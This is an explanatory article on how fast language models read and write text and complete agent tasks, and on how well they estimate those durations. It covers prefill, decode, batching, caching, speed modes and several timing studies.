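# How language models estimate their own reading speed, generation time and task duration

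## What is a model being asked when it is asked how long something will take?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. People now give them work that used to take a person an afternoon or a week, such as summarizing a book, drafting a report or repairing software. A user may first ask how long the work will take. A person can usually give a rough answer from experience. Models often get the answer wrong, and they often need much less time than any person would.

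The question "How long would it take you to read this 200,000-word novel?" has very different answers for a person and a model. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 800 minutes, a little over thirteen hours. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so the novel comes to perhaps 260,000 tokens. At 5,000 tokens a second, the model finishes in 52 seconds, about 900 times faster than the person. These speeds are round figures for illustration, and real ones vary with the reader, the hardware and how a company runs the model. But even if the person read five times faster and the model five times slower, the model would still be more than thirty times faster.

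Both answers are in wall-clock time, the time an outside clock measures from the request to the finished result. The model first processes its input, many tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill, which is the nearest thing it has to reading. It then generates its output in a phase called decode, normally one token after another, so a longer reply takes longer. Many models also generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and those take time too.

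Longer jobs usually go to an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a command line or a web browser. The harness is the software that runs the model, passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two examples. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of 222 tasks that tests how agents estimate and control their runtime, uses "agent" to mean the model and its harness together. That is the sensible unit to time, since the user waits for both.

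### Which duration, and when

"How long will it take you?" can refer to several durations. Reading time is mostly prefill, and generation time is mostly decode. The duration of a whole task includes both, often many times over, plus the time spent running test suites, loading pages and restarting failed attempts. A model could estimate its writing speed fairly well and still be far off on a coding job, because most of the time went to something other than generating text.

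It also matters whether a model is asked for a forecast before the work or a retrospective estimate after it. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked language models both kinds of question, using 68 tasks that ranged from a haiku to a regular-expression engine. For the forecast, the model was given a description of a task and asked for a specific estimate in seconds. For the retrospective estimate, it was shown the task and its own response, and asked how long generating that response had taken.

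A model can also say which of two tasks will take it longer, without estimating either time. This is easier in one respect, because the model can get the order right with no idea of the scale. When Garikaparthi drew pairs at random, the models scored almost perfectly, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other and a rule of thumb such as "code takes longer than summaries" was enough. To get an informative test, Garikaparthi had to pick 26 pairs on which such rules tend to fail.

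With agents there is a further complication, which is that the forecast can affect the work. In an early study Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to print an estimate as their very first line and then carry on with the task. An agent that has just written "90 minutes" may work for longer or shorter because of it. In the later experiments they took the forecast in one session and timed the work in another, with no requested duration and no time limit. The wall-clock time of such a run is the agent's natural runtime. (Telling an agent to work for an hour is something else again. That is an instruction, and an agent can follow it by checking a clock, with no idea of how long the task needs.)

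Even the "actual" time depends on when the researcher starts and stops the clock. Garikaparthi timed commercial models from the request to the end of the response, including network delay, but timed models on local hardware only from the start of generation. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed the agent from outside its working environment, from when it received the task until the session ended. These choices are all reasonable, but on a task of a few seconds, network delay can be a noticeable share of the time counted as correct.

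### What a model has to go on

When it answers, a model can draw on what it learned about durations from its training text, a timestamp if someone supplies one, and any timings in the conversation. According to Garikaparthi, it has no information about its own speed or how much time has passed since it began generating.

Generation time is hard to forecast without knowing the speed. In Garikaparthi's example, generating 200 tokens of code takes 4 seconds on an A100 (a data-center chip), 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed version of the model. The request is the same in each case, so the model can't work out from it which of the three times is right.

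As for elapsed time, a model does have something that looks a bit like a clock. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep track of the order of tokens. But as Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, point out, a token's position is not the same thing as elapsed wall-clock time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relation between the two as

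$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

where $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and $V$ is the seconds each one takes. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 500-token reply takes 10 seconds. So token count can stand in for time on the output side, provided that $V$ is fixed and the model has a value for it. On the input side the relation breaks down. A user may spend ten minutes typing one line, or one second pasting in a chapter, and the model receives only the text. Between messages it does no computing at all, so an hour's pause leaves no trace unless somebody writes the time down.

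Wang and colleagues tested whether models connect the length of a text with the time taken to generate it. They gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time without token counts in the prompt, and 93% to 100% of the time with them. The paper concludes that language models can perceive the passage of time. That seems too strong, because the replies were finished texts from other systems and the prompt stated that one model had produced them all at a constant speed, so the models only had to compare lengths. The test does support the claim that models associate longer text with longer generation time. This gives them a rough $T_{\text{tok}}$ but doesn't determine $V$.

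Whether a model has a timestamp depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation, the Claude website and mobile apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, but updates to those prompts do not apply to the developer interface. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could report the date even through the developer interface, apparently because OpenAI inserted it where users could not see it. A date helps with calendar questions but is too coarse to time a reply that takes eight seconds.

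Finer timestamps have to come from the host system, and without them agents behave as though no time had passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents fetch new information when what they have may be out of date, such as a stock price from earlier in the conversation. Without time information, the agents' choices matched those of human annotators about as often as random guesses would. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) found a similar problem in negotiations. Agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they can count from the transcript. When the limit was in wall-clock time, they often did much better if the prompt displayed the time remaining.

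A model can be given the time without it being written in the prompt, but the time still has to come from outside. Siavoshian and colleagues trained a small add-on that passes elapsed seconds directly into a model's internal computations, for decisions such as whether a stored result has expired. The model chose the right action 93% of the time. When the researchers withheld the number, accuracy fell to 55%. When they shuffled the numbers so that each case got a wrong one, accuracy fell to 33%, and the model, which had no measure of time of its own to check against, tended to pick the action that would have suited the wrong time. With comparable training, an ordinary timestamp in the prompt did better, at 99%.

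Agents have more information about elapsed time than chatbots do, because their transcripts fill up with timings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found time cues in every log they examined. Some are durations, such as a tool's report that it finished in 2.34 seconds. Others are timestamps on files or in a code repository's history, and an agent can in principle work out how much time has passed by comparing an early file listing with a later one. Some cues are only the model's own earlier guesses, such as that a step should take about ten minutes. Many harnesses also let an agent run a command that returns the time. A good retrospective estimate from an agent is therefore not evidence of an internal clock, since the agent may have worked it out from the log.

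It is also uncertain what models learn about duration from their training text. Garikaparthi argues that they learn how long tasks take people, but that the text doesn't link a task to the model's own running time. That may be less true of newer models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that an agent could learn how long tools typically take from training data with timestamped tool calls, and that its estimates might also rest on assumptions about generation speed. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

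### Three ways to score an estimate

The simplest measure is the ratio of estimated time to actual time. A ratio above 1 is an overestimate, and one below 1 is an underestimate. A single ratio is easy to interpret, but averaging many can mislead because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Deviation addresses that problem. Each task is scored by the factor by which the estimate missed, so three times too long and three times too short both count as 3. The deviation is the geometric mean of these factors, which for $n$ tasks is the $n$th root of their product. A deviation of 1 means every estimate was exactly right.

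The compression exponent measures whether estimates grow when the tasks do. It is the slope $\beta$ in

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the estimate, $T$ the actual time, $\alpha$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the leftover error. With an exponent of 1, estimates grow in proportion to actual times. With 0.5, a task that takes sixteen times as long gets an estimate only four times as long. With 0, every task gets the same guess on average.

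Suppose three tasks take 5, 15 and 45 minutes. One imaginary model answers "15 minutes" to everything, and another always doubles the true time.

| | Actual | Always "15 minutes" | Always double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 5 min | 15 min | 10 min |
| Medium task | 15 min | 15 min | 30 min |
| Long task | 45 min | 15 min | 90 min |
| Average ratio (geometric mean) | | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Deviation | | 2.1 | 2.0 |
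| Compression exponent | | 0 | 1 |

The doubling model is far more useful than the flat guess, even though the flat guess has a perfect average ratio and the two have almost the same deviation. Anyone who notices the doubling can halve the model's answers and be right every time, but no correction to "15 minutes" can show which task is longer. An exponent of 1 does not mean that the estimates are accurate, so the three measures need to be read together.

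Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found something close to the flat guess in a preliminary study where agents had to rebuild programs from scratch. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, a ratio of 1.16, but its runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes and its compression exponent was only 0.24. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an exponent of 0.19. It forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, a ratio of 4.12. Opus had a much better ratio mostly because it happened to work for about as long as it usually guessed. On its runs of under 25 minutes, its ratio matched GPT-5.5's on the same tasks.

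### An indirect test

Researchers can also use questions about time to test whether a model applies what it knows about itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko relate their work to the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 test of what models know about their identity, capabilities and circumstances. Developers train models to answer when asked directly whether they are a person or an AI, so a correct reply may be little more than a stock phrase. A question about how long it would take to read a novel doesn't mention that distinction, so to answer well, the model has to take into account that it is a model without being prompted to.

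If the model answers "about thirteen hours", it has given a human-default answer, which is right for a person but wrong for the model. This is easy to recognize because the correct durations for a person and for the model are too far apart for an ordinary estimation error to explain the answer. The test doesn't work well when the two durations are close. If an agent needs ninety minutes for a job, a forecast of ninety minutes could come from good knowledge of its own pace or from a habit of saying "an hour and a half".

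The wording matters too. If the question is how long the novel takes to read, without mentioning "you", thirteen hours is a perfectly good answer. In the ordering prompt, Garikaparthi asked which task would take "YOU (the AI)" longer, but the forecast prompt used a plain "you". A model might take that to mean anyone, as people often do, so a human-default answer could come from a model that would describe its own speed correctly if asked more explicitly.

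## How long does it take a model to read a book?

On a large commercial service, a current model can process a 500,000-word book in roughly eight to twenty seconds, while a typical adult would need about 35 hours to read it. On a home computer, the same job might take a model ten minutes or more. Almost all of this time is prefill, because the model needs to write no more than a one-word reply.

### Why a model can take in many pages at once

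Before prefill begins, software cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through the model's layers, which number in the dozens for a large model. Each layer multiplies every token's list by the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. It also mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention.

Because the whole text of a book is available from the start, a chip can process thousands of tokens through a layer together, without finishing page 1 before starting page 2. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes prefill as one parallel pass over the whole prompt, though serving software often splits a long prompt into large chunks. Decode can't work this way, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

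Processing many tokens together also changes what limits the speed. A chip fetches the weights from memory and does arithmetic with them at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the time. Fetching is slower for a single token, but with a long input the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the work is called compute-bound.

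*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates where the change happens on one Google chip, the TPU v5e. The chip can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each weight takes up two bytes and each token needs two operations per weight, so about 240 tokens are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and a long book has thousands of times that many.

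The amount of arithmetic does not simply grow in proportion to the length of the book. A common approximation is

$$\text{operations} \approx 2PN + 4N^2dL$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $N$ the number of input tokens, $d$ the length of each token's list and $L$ the number of layers. The first term is the multiplication by the weights. The second is attention, which grows with the square of the length because each token draws on all the earlier ones.

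The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* applies these formulas to a model with about 70 billion weights and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where attention accounts for only 2% of the operations. With the same formulas, attention exceeds all other operations combined at about 53,000 tokens, and for a book of 670,000 tokens it takes nearly thirteen times as many operations as the rest. Reading the book therefore takes almost 9,000 times as many operations as reading the prompt, although the book is only about 650 times as long.

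This is why many newer models don't use full attention in every layer. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention, which takes less computation, for every layer of full attention. This cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter. In other models, each token attends to only a selection of earlier tokens or a fixed window of recent ones.

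### The calculation for a 500,000-word book

The best source on human reading speed is *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 238 words a minute, 500,000 words take 35 hours. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so most would take 28 to 48 hours.

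Few people in these studies read for nearly that long, but Brysbaert found no evidence that people read faster in short tests than in longer ones. The short tests did give more scattered results. In the longest study, people read for 80 minutes in each of five conditions and averaged 218 words a minute. At that speed, the book would take 38 hours. The participants were mostly university students, so the general population may be somewhat slower.

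Reading speed also depends on the reader's purpose. Brysbaert describes a theory by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, whose speeds range from 138 words a minute for memorizing to 650 for scanning for particular words. At those speeds the book would take 60 hours to memorize and 13 hours to scan, so a person who gets through it in a few minutes has not read it in any ordinary sense.

For a model, the reading time is

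$$T_{\text{read}} = T_{\text{wait}} + \frac{N}{R}$$

where $T_{\text{wait}}$ covers network delay and any queue, $N$ is the number of input tokens and $R$ is the prefill rate. A 500,000-word book comes to about 670,000 tokens. Leaving out the wait, it takes 134 seconds at 5,000 tokens a second and about 13 seconds at 50,000.

Those two rates are only illustrations, but Epoch AI has measured real ones. It sent OpenAI's and Anthropic's models passages of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. It turned reasoning off, told the models to reply with the single word "OK", and recorded the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the reply. That delay includes network delay, queueing and generating one token, but with an input this long most of it should be prefill.

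Epoch AI then fitted a curve to each model's results. Reading those curves at 670,000 tokens gives the following times.

| Reader | Time for the book | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person, non-fiction | 35 hours | 238 words a minute |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 seconds | 84,000 tokens a second |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 seconds | 73,000 tokens a second |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 seconds | 51,000 tokens a second |
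| Claude Opus 5 | 16 seconds | 41,000 tokens a second |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 seconds | 33,000 tokens a second |

The models read about 6,000 to 16,000 times faster than the person. The comparison between model families is rougher than it looks in the table, because OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently and the same book won't have exactly the same token count in both.

A model's reading speed can also change with the length of the input. For GPT-5.6 Terra, another 10,000 tokens add 0.07 seconds when the input is already 100,000 tokens long, and 0.22 seconds when it is a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they add about 0.13 seconds at either length. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that full attention accounts for much less of the computation in the Claude models, though Anthropic hasn't published the details.

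Other services can be much slower. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) timed Mistral-Small-2603, a model from the French company Mistral, with inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. Excluding the time spent writing, the paper's fitted formulas give about 15 seconds for 200,000 tokens through Mistral's own service, and 12 seconds on two H200 data-center chips that the researchers ran themselves. Epoch AI's curves give two to six seconds for an input of that length. The Mistral model uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion weights per token, so using few weights per token doesn't guarantee fast reading. About three quarters of the 15 seconds comes from the part of the formula that grows with the square of the input's length.

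### What changes the answer

More chips help, but doubling them doesn't halve the time. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compared one small desktop machine with two. When the two machines processed each chunk of an 8,192-token prompt together, the time to first token was 0.60 to 0.82 times as long as with one. Alternatively, each machine can hold half of the layers, so the second processes one chunk while the first starts on the next. With $k$ chunks this ideally takes $(k+1)/2k$ of the original time, which is 0.625 for four chunks and close to a half for a whole book. For a 128-token prompt, adding a second machine gave almost no speedup or even slowed processing, probably because exchanging results took so long.

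Home hardware makes a much bigger difference. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports tests of a model on a local machine. On CPUs alone, the time to first token passed 30 seconds soon after prompts exceeded 4,000 tokens. With GPUs added, it stayed below 30 seconds up to 32,000 tokens. At a constant rate, a machine that reads 32,000 tokens in 30 seconds would need more than ten minutes for the book, and one that reads 8,000 tokens in 30 seconds would need more than forty. With full attention, both would take longer.

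Reading time also depends on load, meaning whatever else the service is doing at the time. *VPP* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up long prompts, notes that they can occupy chips for long periods and hold up other requests. The order of work matters too, as Schreiber explains on the technical blog of the AI company Aleph Alpha. Suppose four people each send a prompt that needs ten seconds of prefill. If the service processes all four together, everyone waits 40 seconds, because the computation for the four prompts adds up. If it processes them one at a time, the total work is the same, but the four people wait 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, or 25 on average.

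Epoch AI suspects that queueing and routing caused much of the scatter in its measurements, which was about 0.3 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.5 seconds for Opus 5. It sent each model one request at a time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model speeds and prices, instead tests with several requests running at once, which is closer to how people use these services. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it repeats the tests every six hours, and one uses a 100,000-token input.

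#### Reading the same book again

Answering a second question about the same book can be much quicker. During prefill, the model saves the numbers that later tokens will need from each earlier token in the KV cache. With prompt caching, a provider can keep this cache and reuse it when another request begins with exactly the same text, so the model has to process only the new text.

*LAPS* (2026), which describes a system for scheduling prefill, gives the computation needed to add $L$ new tokens to a saved history of $H$ tokens. The attention part grows as $L^2 + 2HL$, and the rest grows with $L$ alone. Adding a 100-token question to a saved 670,000-token book therefore takes less than a three-thousandth of the arithmetic needed to process both from scratch. The chip still has to fetch the saved numbers from memory, which takes some time.

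Prices reflect some of this saving. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (High) vs. Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal input price for both models. With Opus 4.8, the book would cost about $3.35 as new input and $0.34 from the cache. Prices don't measure speed, though, because a company can charge what it likes.

The saving also depends on reusing the text before the cache expires and on matching it exactly. In Epoch AI's tests, the Anthropic cache lasted five minutes. If something near the start of the prompt changes, the model has to process everything after it again. Krupp and colleagues put a random number at the beginning of every prompt to keep caching from affecting their measurements. A user who puts the date and time above the book could lose the saving by accident.

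#### When the book doesn't fit

The maximum number of tokens a model can process at once is called its context window. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models that Epoch AI tested have context windows of about a million tokens, so a 670,000-token book fits with room for questions, but a million-word book would not.

The harness may set a smaller limit than the model's own. Epoch AI reports that Codex by default compacts its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens, replacing earlier material with a shorter version. So the same GPT-5.6 model that could take in the whole book at once through the developer interface would have to read it in parts through Codex.

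Reading the book in parts can reduce the time spent on prefill. By Krupp and colleagues' formula for Mistral's service, reading it in four quarters would take about 43 seconds in total. A single pass would take over two minutes, if the formula held at that length and the service allowed it, because the model would have to relate each token to a much longer text. But reading in parts means the model would process the last quarter without direct access to the first. It would need notes to connect the two, and writing 1,000 tokens of notes on each part would add about 35 seconds.

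#### What a model could safely say

Despite these large differences, a model still reads the book far faster than a person does. On a commercial service the book takes seconds, or perhaps a few minutes if the service is slow or the book has to be split. On a weak home machine it could take an hour or more. A model asked about a 500,000-word book could therefore answer "probably well under a few minutes on a commercial service" without knowing which chips it runs on.

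A model couldn't justify an estimate of "13 seconds" without knowing the prefill rate at the book's length, the state of the queue, whether the text is already in the cache and whether the harness will split it up.

### Processing a book is not the same as understanding it

When people say that a model has read a book, they may mean that the text was in its training data, that the model has processed the text in the current conversation, or that it can use what the book says. The times above are for processing the text in a conversation.

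If a famous novel was in the training data, a model may be able to discuss it after prefilling only the question. "I've already read it" is then a fair answer to a question about reading time, though it may not be what the user wanted to know. Training on a book doesn't give the model a copy to consult, so it may remember the plot but get details wrong. It also doesn't speed up prefill if the user pastes the book in, because the chip does the same arithmetic for familiar and unfamiliar text.

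A model does the same arithmetic for nonsense as for meaningful text. Krupp and colleagues filled their prompts with random sentences because they only needed text of a certain length. Epoch AI used real books but told the models not to think or analyze. Neither experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about the text, and the times would have been the same if it couldn't.

Brysbaert's human reading speeds come only from studies in which people read for comprehension or pleasure, and in most of them the researchers asked questions about the text. People can't read faster than about 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, so a very fast time is evidence that a person skimmed, but a fast prefill isn't evidence that a model skimmed or that it understood the text.

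A fairer comparison would include the time the model takes to do something with the book, which can be longer than the reading. Artificial Analysis gives times to first token of 16 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 seconds for Claude Opus 4.8, both on high reasoning settings, and most of that time is probably reasoning. Even if a model spent a minute reading the book and thinking about a question, it would be about 2,000 times faster than a person who only read the book.

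Whether the answer would be any good is harder to say, because the companies' products offer mixed evidence. Epoch AI reports that senior OpenAI employees advise against raising Codex's default limit of 272,000 tokens, and that avoiding an overloaded context is one of OpenAI's design goals for Codex. The models might use very long inputs less well, but the advice could also reflect price and speed, since OpenAI charges more for requests above that length and each extra page takes its models longer to process than the last. Anthropic lets its Claude 5 models use a million tokens in Claude Code by default, though this doesn't show that the models make good use of everything in that window.

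A proper test would include questions about different parts of a long book, some of which require combining passages hundreds of pages apart. The book would have to be new or altered, because a model could otherwise answer correctly from its training, without using the text provided.

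## What decides how long a model takes to write a text or finish a coding task?

Models write far more slowly than they read. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read long books at tens of thousands of tokens a second. On its standard setting it writes only about 54 tokens a second, judging by the output speeds in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). A model generating 80 tokens a second writes a 1,000-word essay (about 1,330 tokens) in about 17 seconds, but a person typing 40 words a minute without pausing would need 25 minutes.

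A model may also generate reasoning tokens before the essay, and these can take longer than the essay itself. The time for one reply is roughly

$$T_{\text{write}} = T_{\text{read}} + \frac{N_{\text{reason}} + N_{\text{answer}}}{r}$$

where $T_{\text{read}}$ is the time to process the request, $N_{\text{reason}}$ and $N_{\text{answer}}$ are the numbers of reasoning and answer tokens, and $r$ is the decode rate. At 80 tokens a second, 5,000 reasoning tokens add about 63 seconds, so the essay takes about 80 seconds in all. The length of the finished text is therefore a poor guide to how long the model took.

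A coding task consists of many such replies, with commands and test runs in between. Its duration depends on both the decode rate and how the agent does the work.

### Why tokens come one after another

To generate a token, the model runs a pass through all its layers and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass. The model can't work on the tenth token until the software has picked the ninth, because that choice could change every token after it.

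For each pass, the chip also has to fetch the model's weights from memory. With a single user, each fetch produces only one token, whereas in prefill it processes thousands, so the fetch takes much longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch each second, then limits the speed. The chip company Cerebras describes the same bottleneck on graphics chips in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026).

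Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and runs on a group of chips that can fetch 14,000 gigabytes a second. Fetching the weights once takes a hundredth of a second, so one user can't get more than 100 tokens a second, however fast the chips do arithmetic. Storing each weight in one byte would double that limit. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token can also go faster, because the chips have less to fetch.

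### How sharing chips affects speed

A provider that ran the chips for one user at a time would leave most of their arithmetic capacity idle. Providers therefore use batching, in which the chips fetch the weights once and use them to generate the next token for many users. The chips still have to fetch each user's KV cache separately. If fetching from memory is the only limit, the time per token is

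$$t = \frac{W + BK}{M}$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $B$ the number of users in the batch, $K$ the size of each user's cache and $M$ the memory bandwidth. With the same imaginary model and a cache of 2 gigabytes per user, the formula gives these speeds.

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Speed for each user | Total for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 99 tokens/s | 99 tokens/s |
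| 10 | 11 ms | 88 tokens/s | 875 tokens/s |
| 50 | 17 ms | 58 tokens/s | 2,917 tokens/s |
| 100 | 24 ms | 41 tokens/s | 4,118 tokens/s |

The first few extra users slow the others down by almost nothing. After that, adding users raises total output but reduces each user's speed. Going from 100 users back to 10 would roughly double each user's speed, but the chips would produce less than a quarter as many tokens, so the provider would have to charge over four times as much per token to earn the same.

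The formula is a simplification, since arithmetic and communication between chips also slow down large batches in real systems. But it shows why the same model's decode rate can fall when other people send more requests, or during a long conversation as the user's own cache grows.

### Ways to speed up decode

*Speculative decoding* can produce more than one token per pass of the large model. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, as it processes a prompt in prefill, because the guessed text is already there. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With the usual acceptance rule, this doesn't change the probabilities of the final text.

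If the large model accepts each guess with probability $a$ and the draft model makes $k$ guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With speculative decoding, a model that checks four guessed tokens at a time produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass when it accepts 80% of the guesses and 1.9 when it accepts half. The real speedup is smaller because drafting and checking also take time. The speedup also depends on the text. Routine code is easier to guess than a poem, so the same model on the same chips can write the code faster.

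*Diffusion language models* start from a block of blanks or noise and fill in or revise many positions in each pass, rather than generating one token at a time. If a model needs 32 passes for a block of 256 tokens, it averages eight tokens per pass, although each pass involves more arithmetic. Generation time depends largely on the number of passes, so multiplying the token count by a fixed time per token doesn't work well. Garikaparthi cites these models, along with speed modes and specialized hardware, as reasons to treat runtime as a property of the whole system that serves a model.

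*Specialized chips* reduce the time spent fetching weights. Each Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Large models are split by layer across several chips. The 70-billion-weight model above would need at least four just for its weights. According to Cerebras, the weights stay on the chips while the tokens move through the layers from chip to chip.

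### One model at several speeds

OpenAI uses these chips for Ultrafast, which it introduced in August 2026 as a limited preview for selected customers. OpenAI says Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Through its developer interface, OpenAI also sells a Fast mode that runs Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol*. If Sol reached these speeds throughout, generating the essay and its 5,000 reasoning tokens would take the following times.

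| Speed mode for GPT-5.6 Sol | Decode rate | 6,330 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 54 tokens/s | 118 seconds |
| Fast | up to about 134 tokens/s | 47 seconds |
| Ultrafast | up to 750 tokens/s | 8 seconds |

These are company maximums, and the standard rate is only inferred from the other two Ultrafast figures. Diario TI notes that OpenAI didn't publish a method that would show how often requests reach the top speed.

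Coding tools also have speed modes. OpenAI's *Speed*, a page of the Codex documentation, lists a Fast mode that runs GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 1.5 times faster, using 2.5 times as many credits for GPT-5.5 and twice as many for GPT-5.4. The speed figure may be out of date, since Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI*, reports that the Fast mode label in Codex was corrected from 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is faster still, at more than 1,000 tokens a second according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), but it is a separate, smaller model, so its speed doesn't show how fast the full-sized model can run.

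In Claude Code, fast mode makes supported models up to 2.5 times faster. Anthropic describes it as the same model in a configuration that favors speed over cost. When it launched in February 2026, it cost six times the normal price for Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *Claude*). Smaller batches would produce this kind of trade between speed and price, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain how fast mode works.

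The speed can also change partway through a session. When a user reaches the fast mode rate limit, Claude Code drops to standard speed and returns to fast mode after a cooldown. The two modes keep separate caches, so after a switch the model has to process part or all of the conversation again. An agent's runtime estimate could be accurate for fast mode but well off if the agent hits the limit.

The route a request takes also affects task time, even without a speed mode. The software company WorkOS compared four runs through OpenAI's developer interface with four through Codex's own service. The developer interface took 1,544 seconds at 39.2 output tokens a second over the whole run, and Codex's service took 2,230 seconds at 28.1. Both work out to about 60,000 tokens, so almost all of the extra eleven minutes or so came from slower service. WorkOS attributes the gap to the route, which is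 plausible, but four runs per route is a small sample, and all 20 errors in the test occurred in the Codex runs.

### The time for a whole task

In each step of an agent's work, the model processes the new material, generates some reasoning and a command, and waits while a tool runs. The total time is

$$T_{\text{task}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left( T_{\text{prefill},i} + \frac{n_i}{r_i} + T_{\text{tool},i} + T_{\text{overhead},i} \right)$$

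where $S$ is the number of steps, $n_i$ the number of tokens the model generates in step $i$ and $r_i$ the decode rate at that point. Overhead includes network delay, queueing and the harness's own work.

Suppose a coding task has 60 steps, and the model generates 800 tokens per step at 80 tokens a second. Decoding then takes 10 seconds per step. Running tools adds 3 seconds, and overhead adds 1. The overhead includes prefill, which is short because caching saves the model from processing the whole conversation again. Each step therefore takes 14 seconds, and the task takes 14 minutes.

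| Decode rate | Generating tokens | Tools and overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s | 20 min | 4 min | 24 min |
| 80 tokens/s | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| 160 tokens/s | 5 min | 4 min | 9 min |
| 750 tokens/s | 1 min | 4 min | 5 min |

Halving the decode rate adds ten minutes, but doubling it saves only five. The total can't fall below four minutes at any decode rate, because faster decoding doesn't speed up the test suite.

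Cerebras found a gap of this kind on GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work. Ultrafast generates tokens up to 14 times faster than the standard service, but it finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster. If generating tokens takes up a share $f$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole task becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. With $s = 14$, a speedup of 5.6 means that generation originally took about 88% of the time. The share would be higher if decode sped up by less than the maximum. The calculation assumes that the model wrote about as much in both modes and that nothing else got faster. Cerebras also ran the test itself and sells the chips, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

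Adding up the time for each step gives the total only when the steps run one after another. Some agents start subagents that work on parts of a task in parallel, and the wait for that work is then as long as the slowest subagent takes. Three subagents that take 4, 5 and 9 minutes add 9 minutes to the wait, although together they do 18 minutes of work.

Running tools can also take longer than the rest of the task. If the agent in the example ran a five-minute test suite four times, the task would take 34 minutes, and the model would be generating nothing for most of that time.

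### How the agent's behavior changes the total

The numbers of steps and tokens in the formula depend largely on what the agent does, as well as on the task. The agent may write a fix after reading two files or after reading twenty. If it abandons its first approach after 40 steps and starts over, the example task takes over nine minutes longer. Doubling the tokens in each step adds ten minutes, the same as halving the decode rate.

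Many products have a reasoning effort setting, and a higher level generally makes a model generate more reasoning tokens. The setting doesn't fix the number of tokens, because the model may still reason briefly about one problem and at length about another. Speed modes are a separate control, and Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with lower effort to get the quickest answers to simple tasks.

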